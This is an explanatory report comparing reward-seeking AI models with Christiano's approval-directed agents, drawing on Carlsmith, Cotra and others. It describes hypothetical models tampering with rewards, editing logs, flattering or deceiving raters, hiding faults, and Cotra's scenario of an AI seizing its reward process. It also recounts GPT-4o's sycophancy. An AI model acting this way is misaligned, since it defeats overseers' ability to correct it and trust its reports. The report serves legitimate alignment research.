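# Reward-on-the-episode seekers and approval-directed agents compared

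## Ratings, episodes and the question at issue

A reward-on-the-episode seeker is an AI model that understands how its developers train it and wants a high training score on its current stretch of behaviour as an end in itself. Carlsmith (2023) gave it this name in *Scheming AIs*. An approval-directed agent is an AI system that picks each action by estimating how highly a particular person, its overseer, would rate it. Both act to earn good ratings, but the first is usually listed as a way AI training could go wrong, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the second in 2014 as a safer alternative to machines that pursue goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says that the AI safety community often treats reward-seeking as a central case of misaligned AI, alongside scheming, which means scoring well in training in order to gain power later.

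If reward-on-the-episode seekers and approval-directed agents are the same thing under two descriptions, either the alarm about the first or the proposal to build the second is a mistake. Finding out whether they are the same requires some knowledge of how developers train models on ratings.

### How training on ratings works

A language model is a network whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set these by training the network to predict the next fragment of a word across an enormous body of writing. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model at this stage completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continues with text about state governors, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model that has gone through further training answers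 in two sentences.

Reinforcement learning from ratings is a large part of that further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Developers give the model a prompt, rate the responses it writes, and adjust the weights to make higher-rated kinds of response more likely and lower-rated kinds less likely. This loop has four stages: the behaviour, the rating, the recorded score, and the update to the weights.

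Suppose a model writes four answers to one question and they score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, an average of 0.6. In one common family of methods, the strength of the push towards or away from each answer is the difference between its score and the average. The update therefore pushes the model towards the first answer with a strength of 0.3 and away from the last two with strengths of 0.1 and 0.2. The second answer gives no push. Over many thousands of prompts, these updates change the model's habits substantially.

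People cannot read and score every answer, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to do it for them. People compare pairs of answers and say which is better, and the reward model learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which one people will choose. A gap of zero predicts even odds, and a gap of two predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88 per cent of the time. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach others followed, Lambert reports that the reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts and then supplied the scores for training on another 31,000. Because a reward model only roughly matches human judgement, the model being trained may learn to give answers that score highly but that people don't like. To limit this, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score that grows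 as the model drifts from its starting point.

Reward models are no longer the only substitute for human scoring. Some developers have a language model grade each answer against a checklist. Lambert prints a checklist for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition, and its first item requires exactly five artifacts. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result. In this report, *rater* means the person, model or program whose scores supply the reward in training.

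The *overseer* of an approval-directed agent is the person, perhaps with help from AI, whose judgement the agent tries to predict when it chooses what to do. That person may also rate the agent's behaviour in training, but need not. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "overseer" for whatever the source of the reward is, which merges the two roles. That is harmless when the only topic is training, but it causes confusion in a comparison of these two agents, because a reward-on-the-episode seeker cares about the score that somebody actually enters, while an approval-directed agent cares about what the overseer would say.

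Finally, the *reward process* is the whole chain that turns behaviour into an update. In Carlsmith's breakdown, which is much like the loop above, something collects information about the behaviour, something evaluates it, a computer stores the result, and the training program uses that result to change the weights. In ordinary training these links agree. If the sensors show a coffee-making robot making good coffee, the rating is high, the stored number is high and the update strengthens what the robot did. A model that cared about one link would therefore look much like a model that cared about another, unless something broke the chain.

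### Where an episode ends

In Lambert's textbook setting, an episode is one prompt and one completion, with one score for the whole answer. Episodes can be longer when a model uses tools. A model repairing software may read files, run commands and edit code over many steps before a person or program checks the outcome. All of those actions, including unnecessary ones, then share a single reward. So a conversation may contain several episodes, if raters score each reply separately, or a single episode may include hundreds of actions.

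These are episodes in the everyday sense, units that developers find convenient to score. Carlsmith's stricter definition is the one that matters here. An episode, in his sense, ends at the point after which a model could ignore everything that happens without training actively penalising it for doing so. Where that point falls depends on whether later events affect the training updates, whatever developers call an episode.

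The two senses can differ in surprising ways. Carlsmith discusses a game in which an agent chooses once a day between taking 1 point for itself and handing 10 points to the next day's agent. If we call each day an episode, the agent should learn to take the point. David Krueger and colleagues tested this with simple agents in 2020. Agents trained with the most basic version of the method above did take the point. But some agents trained with another standard method, Q-learning, ended up handing over the 10 points almost 90 per cent of the time, even though that algorithm ignored rewards from later days.

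The cause seems to be that Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each choice. An agent that usually gives also usually receives 10 points from the day before, and those points inflate its estimate for giving. With the right starting values, the agent therefore keeps giving. In such a case, training favours sacrificing reward on one day for reward on the next, even though the developers believed each day was a separate episode, so the real episode is longer than a day.

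A rater might score a business decision today by the profit she expects it to make in five years. Carlsmith does not count this as a five-year episode, because the training update depends on her prediction, not on the actual profit. A model can therefore learn to take actions that look good for the distant future even if its training depends only on what happens today.

### Training signal and motivation

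In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had begun flattering users. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. The company tentatively concluded that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward it.

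If flattering answers earn higher scores, the updates make flattery more likely, whether or not the model has any notion of a thumbs-up. The episode can therefore be explained without assuming that the model wanted thumbs-ups, though that is a natural way to describe it.

Ringer (2022) explains in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* that in the standard method of reinforcement learning, the model acts first, and the training program then works out the scores and alters the weights. The model never receives the score. People tend to picture the process differently, as a dog that likes biscuits and learns to sit because sitting brings more of them. In Ringer's alternative analogy, a breeder asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do, kills the others and repeats the process. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog was ever given a biscuit.

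Selection of this kind determines how a model behaves on the training tasks but leaves much open about why. Ringer illustrates this with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in CoinRun, a simple video game. They trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent kept running right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so training did not select for one over the other.

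Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, applies the same reasoning to reward itself. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this, such as those for recognising, grasping and carrying rubbish. The robot may later work out that the button drives its training, but it won't necessarily try to press it, because thoughts about the button played no part in the behaviour that training strengthened. Turner also describes how a wish for reward can arise if something first prompts the thought of reward. If someone bites into a pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be, that thought helps cause the bite and may be strengthened along with the other causes.

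A model can still know about its training, since language models learn from text and plenty of text describes how developers train them. It could know what a reward process is, and care about it, without ever receiving a score as an input. Ringer goes too far in treating it as obvious that no model will learn the goal of getting more reward. Carlsmith accepts the safer conclusion that reinforcement learning makes high-scoring actions more likely, but that the structure of training does not settle whether a given course of training also produces a model that wants the score. Carlsmith thinks it natural to expect that a model would want this, while Turner doubts that reward will become a trained agent's main aim.

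### Tampering and manipulation

An agent that wants a high rating can get one by doing good work or by cheating, and there are two quite different ways to cheat.

*Tampering* is changing the recorded rating without changing the rater's opinion. For example, a student breaks into the school's computer and changes a C to an A, but the teacher still thinks the essay was mediocre. *Manipulation* is changing the rater's opinion by misleading the rater. For example, a student hands in an essay full of invented quotations, and the teacher gives it an A because she is impressed by how much the student seems to have read. The recorded grade matches her opinion, but the invented quotations misled her.

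The literature does not use these words consistently. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use "tampering" for any inappropriate influence on the reward process, including both rewriting the program that computes the reward and swaying the feedback people give. One of their examples is the hypothesis that social media algorithms alter users' moods to draw more likes, which is closer to the second student than to the first. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) uses "tampering" more narrowly, for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in what people value. Its preferred term for misleading users into giving good feedback is "feedback gaming", because the model exploits a weakness in the users' judgement without changing that judgement.

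The narrower distinction is more useful for comparing the two agents, since an agent could have a motive for only one of the two kinds of cheating. For example, an agent that cares only about what its overseer would think has no obvious use for a forged database entry, but it might have a use for a misleading argument.

Some cases are close to the line between tampering and manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues built a toy grid world in which an agent scores by moving blocks while monitored by a camera. The intended behaviour is to score with one block, but ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that blocked the camera and scored twice. This is better described as tampering, because the reward comes from a simple rule applied to the camera's view and there is no opinion to mislead. If a human rater were judging from the same view, blocking the camera would be manipulation, because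 the rater would believe something false about what happened.

### A hypothesis and a design

A reward-on-the-episode seeker is a hypothesized kind of model that training could produce without anyone intending it. An approval-directed agent, by contrast, is a design. It specifies how a system should choose its actions, but not how to obtain a system that actually chooses that way.

A developer could aim for an approval-directed agent and get a reward-on-the-episode seeker. Suppose a team trains a model on an overseer's ratings, hoping for an agent that takes whatever action the overseer would endorse after careful thought. Such an agent would score well in training, but a model that wanted high scores would do equally well as long as the recorded ratings matched the overseer's considered opinion.

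Christiano argues that an agent that acts only on what its overseer would approve of is easier to specify than one with its own goals, and does less damage when the specification is slightly wrong. Carlsmith and others who worry about reward seekers reply, in effect, that a model that wants high ratings has a reason to take control of whatever produces them. Sceptics of the contrast hold that approval and reward are interchangeable as training signals, so relabelling one as the other does not change the resulting model.

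## The case for approval-directed agents

Christiano first published the proposal on 1 December 2014, in an essay called *Approval directed agents*. It describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an artificial agent, Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything because Arthur only predicts his ratings, so he can oversee many such agents at once while, in Christiano's example, he relaxes on the beach.

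Let V(a) be the rating Hugh would give action a after thinking it over. Arthur picks the action with the highest expected V(a). Most writers on AI safety at the time had in mind a goal-directed agent, which has a function U that scores outcomes and picks the action with the highest expected U. In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the move it thinks most likely to win, while Arthur plays the move he expects Hugh would rate highest.

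The difference is smaller than it first appears, because Hugh cares about outcomes too. Christiano advises him to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. Arthur's choices therefore depend on consequences, but only on ones Hugh could foresee. Arthur won't play a winning move it has found if Hugh would never grasp the point of the move.

### The claimed advantages

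An overseer who rates actions needs to know far less than one who rates outcomes. Christiano starts from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which a designer describes a way of finding out what is good, such as asking what a certain person would conclude after long reflection, instead of writing down the answer. If Hugh, the overseer, has to score outcomes, he may in principle have to evaluate the whole future of the universe. In *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year later, Christiano says Hugh would need to learn more than humanity yet knows, become radically wiser and settle what kind of society we want to live in. To judge an AI system's next action, Hugh only needs the knowledge the system has.

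Christiano illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the AI's evidence suggests the diamond is more likely to be in box A. An overseer who has the same evidence, and at least as long to think, will also favour box A. An AI that picks the box it predicts he would favour will therefore choose the same box as an AI that looks for the diamond directly. A wiser overseer might work out where the diamond is, but the AI could not predict his answer without working it out too. This argument is strong, provided the overseer can learn everything the AI knows. Christiano leaves open whether people can do that, even with help from AI assistants.

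The design also leaves most decisions open to revision. An AI with the wrong goal may never correct it, because giving up the goal would make the AI less likely to achieve it. Designers could also lock in a bad theory of rational choice, bad starting assumptions about probabilities, or a bad way of handling infinite quantities. Arthur doesn't need permanent answers to these questions. If its current theory of choice implies it should do something repugnant, Hugh would rate that action badly, so Arthur won't take it. Arthur can also change how it reasons, or accept a better overseer, if Hugh would approve.

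The same reasoning applies to switching Arthur off. Suppose Hugh has firmly told it to shut down, and Arthur believes it could help him more by continuing to run. A goal-directed agent might have a reason to keep running, but Arthur shuts down if Hugh would rate that more highly, and it takes little insight into people to predict that he would. Christiano concedes that this doesn't explain how an agent should doubt its own reasoning, because the approach leaves that problem to the human.

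Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage. Suppose Hugh feels apathetic and would only glance at each proposed action before rating it. Arthur would then behave listlessly, and Hugh would notice and could fix the problem. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous, because it has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. Arthur has no such reason unless Hugh would approve of hiding the error.

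This argument works best when the errors in Hugh's ratings don't favour any particular kind of action. It is weaker if Hugh overrates certain kinds of action, because an agent that compares many actions and takes the highest-rated one will tend to choose those. Christiano accepts that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. He proposes applying the approval rule to Arthur's steps of reasoning as well as to its outward actions, so that Arthur would not look for such errors.

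An agent that wants some outcome generally has a reason to keep wanting it, since its future self will then keep working towards it. Arthur wants to stay approval-directed only because Hugh, its overseer, would disapprove of a change to the way it makes decisions. If Hugh would approve of the change, Arthur would make it. Christiano counts this as a merit because Arthur won't resist changes as Hugh grows wiser, but it also makes Arthur only as stable as Hugh.

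### The limit on Arthur's ability

Arthur will only choose an action if both it and Hugh would see the action's merits, so the weaker judge of the two limits how well Arthur can act. Rohin Shah, who summarised the proposal in the Alignment Newsletter, points out that an agent playing the chess moves Hugh most approves of would probably lose to Garry Kasparov. Given this limit, it is fair to ask why Hugh would want such an agent.

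Christiano argues that an approval-directed agent, Arthur, saves time for its overseer, Hugh, and that the Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can be much more capable than the real one. The imagined Hugh can think about each decision for longer than any real person could, with powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate much smaller decisions. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to examine, instead of its final moves. If Arthur makes billions of these small choices a second, each of which Hugh would endorse after careful thought, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

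Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer, so that Hugh could then guide a more capable agent. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a hierarchy of such agents that would make the approvals of the human at the top more accurate.

The drawback of these replies is that the more time and help the imagined Hugh has, the less evidence Arthur has about what he would say. Steven Byrnes, in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026), sees value in the basic idea but doesn't accept Christiano's ways of overcoming the limit. He imagines an AI that is supposed to invent futuristic nanotechnology and is considering a plan built on a concept no human has ever heard of. Even a faithful imitation of its present overseer cannot judge that plan. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their training method, MONA. Approving only steps that would help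 with a plan the overseer could complete himself is among the safest options but also the most restrictive.

### How Hugh should score when Arthur is unsure

If Arthur could predict exactly what Hugh would say, Hugh could simply score the best action 1 and every other action 0, and Arthur would do what Hugh would have told it to do. But Arthur is usually unsure, so the scores Hugh chooses matter a great deal.

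In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will collapse. Arthur also thinks that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose that Hugh gives a 1 to whichever action is in fact best and a 0 to the other. Driving across is best if the bridge holds, so it has an expected rating of 0.99, compared with 0.01 for staying off. Arthur therefore drives across and accepts a 1 per cent risk of disaster.

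Under this scoring rule, an action's expected rating is the probability that it is the best one. This is harmless when Arthur is choosing between the two boxes, because either wrong guess is equally bad. It is a problem at the bridge, where one mistake leads to a detour and the other may kill someone.

Christiano suggests two remedies. Hugh can rate actions by what Arthur knew when it chose, and rate driving across highly only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. Hugh can also make the ratings reflect how good or bad each result would be, for example by giving 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for staying off and 0 for a collapse. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99, just below the rating for staying off, so Arthur stays off.

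Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both. Both are easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. Christiano adds that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes favour consulting the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur will then also ask when it only believes it knows.

### Learning approval from examples

To build Arthur, a programmer has to give it some notion of Hugh's approval. In the easiest case Christiano considers, Arthur has a system that can answer questions in ordinary language. The programmer asks the system to predict how Hugh would rate an action on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur does this for each possible action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. At the other extreme, the system can handle only exact mathematical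 statements, so the programmer needs a formal definition of what Hugh would conclude on reflection.

A system that can only learn from labelled examples is an even harder case. Christiano gives a modest illustration from his own programming. He had written a function that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his labels. That model could then have decided when to use each method and when to ask him for more labels.

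In the general version, Arthur starts each step T with a probabilistic model of what it will observe and of approval[T](a), the approval of action a at that step. It takes the action with the highest expected approval[T](a). T then increases by one, and Arthur records what its sensors detect. Hugh may enter a value for any action at any time, including an action Arthur didn't take. Arthur updates its model, and the cycle repeats.

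Christiano compares this agent with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that learns from experience how to maximize its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* notes that AIXI eventually degenerates into hijacking its reward. If AIXI can control the signal that delivers its reward, doing so is an excellent way to get more. If Arthur is clever enough, it will also learn that approval[T](a) means whatever Hugh later enters. Yet Christiano holds that Arthur, unlike AIXI, will not try to manipulate Hugh's judgements.

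His reason is that an action can affect the rating in two ways. It determines which action Hugh is rating, and it may also change how Hugh rates things. AIXI takes both effects into account, while Arthur ignores the second when it compares its options. Christiano's example is an action that raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, although Hugh always rates some alternative 0.1 higher. Suppose that the action is flattering Hugh and the alternative is getting on with the work:

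| | Rating for working | Rating for flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh before flattery | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Hugh after flattery | 0.8 | 0.7 |

An agent that maximises its next reward flatters Hugh, the judge, because flattery changes his mood and earns 0.7, while working earns 0.6. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, compares the ratings Hugh would give the two actions in the same mood. Hugh rates working 0.1 higher than flattering in either mood, so Arthur works regardless of which mood it expects him to be in.

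The argument fails if manipulation would reverse Hugh's preferences. Suppose Arthur could take over Hugh's mind. Hugh would normally rate taking over 0.1 and doing nothing 0.9, but he would swap these ratings if Arthur controlled his mind. To predict the ratings, Arthur therefore has to predict its own action. If it thinks it will take over with probability p, the expected rating is 0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p for taking over and 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p for doing nothing. Taking over has the higher expected rating whenever p is above one half, so Arthur does whichever of the two it expects to do.

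Christiano acknowledged this kind of self-fulfilling prediction but considered it a different and less worrying problem than AIXI's constant incentive to seize its reward. That seems right, though it means "no effort" is too strong. He called the version learned from examples promising, but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

The protection also depends on how the agent uses the ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL* (2020) considers a simplified setting in which agents learn from feedback about the supervisor's preferred action and don't need to plan beyond the next piece of feedback. Even in this setting, standard reinforcement learning algorithms have an incentive to tamper with the feedback. The paper's remedy, decoupled approval, builds on Christiano's proposal and is meant to ensure that an action can't benefit from any corruption it causes in the feedback.

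Byrnes, following Abram Demski, describes the same contrast in terms of plans. An agent that tries to maximise a human's evaluation has a reason to brainwash the human. If the agent instead asks the human as he is now to evaluate its plans, he will rate the brainwashing plan very poorly. But a capable agent may consider billions of plans, far too many for people to check, so it needs a learned substitute for the human. Byrnes regards what happens when the substitute's ratings differ from the human's as an unsolved problem.

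### A second learner that can object

In a later essay, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano set out a version that he said programmers could write at once, given a good enough learning algorithm. It uses two learners, A and B. A proposes actions and B can challenge them. Each time the system needs to act, it follows these steps:

1. The system asks A for an action. In 99 per cent of cases, it carries out the action and moves on to the next decision.
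2. In the other 1 per cent, it asks B whether to challenge the action. If B lets the action stand, the system carries it out and B gets a payoff of 0.
3. If B challenges the action, the system notifies a human operator.
4. The operator investigates, with help from as many other approval-directed agents as she likes. These helpers follow the same steps, except that B gets a chance to challenge every one of their actions.
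5. The operator gives A a payoff of +1 or −1, depending on whether the action seems a good proposal. She gives B a payoff of +1 or −1, depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system drops the action and asks A for a new one.

B gets no reward for staying silent, so it does best to challenge only when it thinks the operator is more likely than not to agree. At most one in a hundred of A's proposals reaches the operator, and far fewer if B seldom objects. A learns to choose actions as though the operator were going to score each one. The system drops every action that the operator scores, so A is never rewarded for an action that the system carries out and can't raise its score through what an action does in the world. A might still raise its score by proposing something that misleads the operator when she examines it.

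Christiano sets a demanding test for this design. Whenever developers can automate a task, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it without needing many more resources, and in a way that the operator would be happy with. For example, if developers could train an AI to design a rocket because doing so served its goal of making paperclips, they should be able to get the same design from an approval-directed agent without unwelcome side effects.

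To pass, the system would have to be nearly as good at explaining its actions as at choosing them. The operator, with her AI helpers, would have to judge those explanations as well as if she were as intelligent as the helpers. A must not be able to learn actions that are useless but immune to criticism, or that compromise the operator's judgement as soon as she looks at them. Christiano admits that explanation alone is hard. Developers can train a system to fly a drone by scoring how well it flies, which is much easier than getting it to explain why a particular adjustment to a motor was the right one.

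As a safeguard, an earlier version passed the output of A and B through a slightly less intelligent filter, C, before the operator saw it. He had already dropped the filter by the time he wrote this, because A and B might find ways to communicate with C, so C's limited intelligence offered no firm protection. He remarked that this might be a bad omen of surprises to come.

### Christiano's doubts and the 2018 republication

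The original essay ends with Christiano's priorities for further research. He asked whether approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer, whether programmers could define approval through examples, and whether an intelligent approval-directed agent would have internal goals after all. He was cautiously optimistic about the first two. He thought the third was probably the most important, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

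Christiano also worried that reflection might change the overseer, Hugh. If Hugh thought about a question for a very long time, or came to believe that he existed only in a thought experiment, his priorities might shift. He might care less about the real world or decide that he was living in a simulation. Christiano proposed keeping the imagined reflection short and ordinary, because Hugh's answer after a few hours at his desk would be easier to predict, and less likely to be strange, than his answer after a thousand years.

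A mistake in specifying the overseer could lead to deception. Suppose Arthur's definition of "Hugh" accidentally picks out some other intelligent being with its own aims. That being would want Arthur to take actions that look reasonable to the real Hugh, because Hugh would otherwise notice the error and fix it. Arthur would then behave well as long as Hugh could correct it. Christiano thought this unlikely, since a botched description of Hugh will usually describe nobody. He was more worried about learning from examples, where an outsider might gain access to the system and enter false ratings. If Arthur expected those ratings, it could change its behaviour before anyone entered them, and might even give the outsider access.

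Arthur might also fail to work out what Hugh approves of, but Christiano doubted that this would be a serious problem. Even a fairly weak reasoner can learn that people tend to disapprove of actions that take control away from them, and simple misunderstandings should leave Arthur inert, not malicious. When a misunderstanding is deeper, Arthur can ask Hugh, since Hugh can approve of the decision to ask.

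Christiano's preferred way of building approval-directed agents was to train them on real ratings. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he warned that systems built to care about reward signals, as reward seekers do, have an incentive to manipulate those signals. Training on real ratings also requires real people to do the reflecting, perhaps for a week at a time, and they may not learn enough to judge what the AI proposes.

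The essay appeared again in 2018, in a series on Christiano's wider research programme, with notes that revise parts of it. The most important note concerns black-box search, in which developers test many possible agents and select among them by behaviour, without understanding how they work inside. In 2014 Christiano had argued that such a search probably couldn't produce an approval-directed agent, because there was too little data on approval and developers would have no control over the agent's internal reasoning. The agent that earned the most approval in tests might also pursue something else afterwards, much as humans, whom evolution selected for reproduction, do not reliably try to have as many children as possible.

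Christiano withdraws that conclusion in his note. He had come to think that powerful black-box search or gradient descent could probably produce approval-directed agents. Developers train today's models by using gradient descent to adjust their weights, so his original conclusion would have ruled out the design for most current AI. He gives no argument for the new view, but says that his main priority had become either making this approach work or understanding exactly what stood in the way.

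## The case that reward seekers are dangerous

Training on an overseer's ratings might produce an approval-directed agent, as Christiano came to think, but it might also produce a model that behaves like one only because it wants the ratings. Carlsmith uses the term "reward-on-the-episode seeker" for a model that wants a high score for its own sake, and only on the current episode. Such a model understands its situation well enough to aim at the score deliberately. The score may come from any component of the reward process, such as the reward model's rating or the number stored in a database.

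A reward seeker differs from a schemer because it values the score for its own sake. It is like an employee who likes getting good performance reviews, while a schemer is more like one who wants them in order to get a raise, except that the schemer wants power.

The restriction to the episode matters just as much, because a model that wanted as much reward as possible over all time might behave well now to gain power later, and Carlsmith would count that model as a schemer. He thinks people are sometimes too quick to assume that a model that wants the reward its training directly pushes it to get also wants to maximise reward over all time. He treats these as pure types for convenience, but expects real models to mix several motives.

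### Wanting the score and wanting the work

Carlsmith distinguishes a reward seeker from a training saint, his term for a model that wants the thing its developers are rewarding. He compares them to two engineers, one who wants to make the widgets her company asked for and one who only wants good performance reviews. The first will usually get good reviews, and so will the second as long as the reviewers can tell a good widget from a bad one.

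Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A training saint wants the coins, and a reward seeker wants the score that comes with them. Training might also produce a model that wants gold objects in general, because coins were the only gold objects it saw in training. If the developers now put gold cupcakes within easy reach but still score only coins, that model goes for the cupcakes and scores badly. The developers can see the mistake and train against it. The saint and the reward seeker both keep collecting coins, so the developers can't use this test to tell them apart. The two behave differently only if the scoring itself fails. For example, if the model can edit the coin counter, the reward seeker has a reason to do so and the saint doesn't.

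Carlsmith admits that the score and the thing scored can be hard to tell apart. The difference is clear enough with coins, but much less clear with something like helpfulness, which a human rater has to judge.

A reward seeker also has a reason to hide its faults. The journalist Kelsey Piper gives the example of a rater who asks a model whether it wants to help people. The model could reply that its only purpose is to help people, or that it wants many things, some of which wouldn't help anyone, and can't fully explain how it makes decisions. Raters would probably prefer the first answer even if the second were true. Training would push any model towards the reassuring answer, but a reward seeker would give it knowing it was false, and would look for other situations where a false answer would increase its reward.

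### Cotra's scenario

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) describes how this could end in a takeover. An imaginary company, Magma, trains a model called Alex on human feedback and other measures of performance across a wide range of tasks, until Alex can do scientific research by itself. Cotra assumes that this training can produce such a model, that Magma races to build the most powerful one it can, and that it takes only basic and obvious safety precautions. She wanted to work out what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover, and she does not present this as the most likely future.

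By the end of its training, Alex knows that it is a machine learning model and knows a lot about the people who rate it. Cotra compares it to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking. This knowledge helps Alex score well when the raters are wrong. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. Alex can also put its effort into what raters notice. It might make Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day while leaving it more exposed to a rare and very costly shortage, a risk that raters don't notice.

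Cotra doesn't think this would do serious harm in the laboratory, since students, advertisers and politicians behave similarly. She worries about where the strategy leads once Magma puts hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex to work. The copies speed up research, including research on AI, until Magma's staff are like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so they base their ratings on broad impressions, such as whether profits are rising.

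At that stage, a model that wants reward has a strong reason to take control of it. Magma can't give Alex the maximum score every time, because training works by scoring some behaviour above other behaviour. If Alex controlled the scores, it could always get the maximum. Suppose, for illustration, that Alex averages 0.8 under human control, and would get 1 after a successful takeover and 0 after a failed one. Attempting a takeover then has a higher expected score than staying under human control if the chance of success is above 80 per cent, and that chance rises as the copies of Alex become more capable.

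How Alex would take over depends on exactly what it wants. If it wants a high number in a database, it could seize the data centre and edit the number. If it wants certain people to enter the number, it could take them hostage. Both are tampering, because the raters think no better of Alex than before. If Alex wants the raters to believe it is doing well, it could take control of everything they see, which is manipulation.

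Cotra also argues that Alex would probably seek control even if it ended up with quite different goals, so her conclusion does not rest on reward-seeking alone. In her account, Alex might go on maximising reward forever after taking over. But the model Carlsmith defines cares only about the current episode, so it gains nothing from a takeover that brings reward only after the episode ends. Carlsmith thinks Cotra's discussion isn't clear enough about this difference. For her argument to apply to his model, the takeover has to be possible within an episode, or the model has to believe that its episode is very long.

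### Punishing each fault that comes to light

Magma might catch Alex in a smaller offence, such as bypassing a security measure. The easy response is to give that action a large negative score, search the records for similar actions, and stage temptations in which Alex loses reward for misbehaving. Cotra expects this to greatly reduce the bad behaviour that Magma can see. But the best-scoring strategy is now to avoid anything that people might discover and punish later, rather than to behave well. A model that learns this strategy becomes more patient and harder to read.

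In the essay's *Appendices*, published on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra adds that correcting old scores would lead Alex to try to maximise its score after all revisions instead.

Cotra suggests that Alex might, for example, edit the log of its actions before the raters read it, or alter the rating website so that a click on thumbs-down registers as a thumbs-up. Magma can stage opportunities like these and punish Alex for taking them, which will make Alex warier of traps. But Alex may one day find a security flaw that it recognises only because it knows more about computer hardware than anybody at Magma, so it can be fairly confident that nobody planted it. Cotra is unsure how often Alex would do such things in the laboratory, and considers them more speculative than playing to the raters' biases.

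More careful raters would catch some of this. For example, Magma could let Alex answer questions from people who believe the Earth is flat and have people who know better score its honesty. Cotra replies that Alex would learn to act as though the best-informed people Magma could plausibly hire were always watching, and would still deceive them wherever it could fool them. That seems right for a model that already wants reward, but it gives no independent reason to think training would produce such a model. Her argument also doesn't cover a company that does much more than punish the bad behavior it finds, such as by taking the steps she suggests of improving computer security and telling raters to reward honest methods instead of good results.

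### Why Carlsmith fears schemers more

Carlsmith agrees that a reward seeker would try to seize the reward process if it had the chance. His comparison with schemers concerns fairly early models, roughly as capable as people, which developers might still be able to control and use to make later models safe. One precaution developers can take with such models is to deny them opportunities to seize the reward process.

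Developers could also test whether a model is a reward seeker. In an honest test, an idea Carlsmith takes from Holden Karnofsky, they truthfully offer the model reward for bad behaviour. For example, they might give it control over every part of the process that scores the current episode and watch whether it sets its own score to the maximum. Unlike a trap, which depends on fooling the model and so gets harder as models get cleverer, an honest test depends on the model believing something true. A reward seeker that believes the offer should accept it, because it wants the reward and doesn't care what the developers do afterwards.

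The same test is much less reliable with a schemer. Developers don't know what a schemer wants, so they don't know what to offer. They might offer it a secure computer cluster to use as it likes, but it may want something computers can't provide, or expect to get far more by continuing to pretend and escaping later.

Everything here depends on whether the model believes the offer. Carlsmith notes that it may not, especially if the developers have tried to deceive it elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) suggests more specifically that the model may suspect the developers will interrupt it as soon as it misbehaves and then train against what it did. Developers could build a reputation for honesty, or train the model to trust them, but neither is certain to work.

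A reward seeker's limited time horizon is another reason for comfort. If no AI could seize the reward process for at least six months, a reward seeker with a shorter episode would have no reason to prepare to seize it. It would also inform on other AI systems it knew were plotting a takeover, if doing so would raise its score. Carlsmith also expects goals with a short horizon to be less ambitious in general. A model that has to make between three and five paperclips by five o'clock can get nearly everything it wants without hurting anyone, which is less true of a model that wants as many paperclips as possible for all time.

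This is less reassuring when episodes are longer, and developers who want models to carry out long projects may well train them on long episodes. Even if an episode lasts only an hour, a model might want the reward recorded for it never to change, and to protect that record it would need to hold power indefinitely. Carlsmith therefore warns developers against editing old rewards, since a model trained this way could learn to care about the edits. In Cotra's scenario, Magma does edit old rewards.

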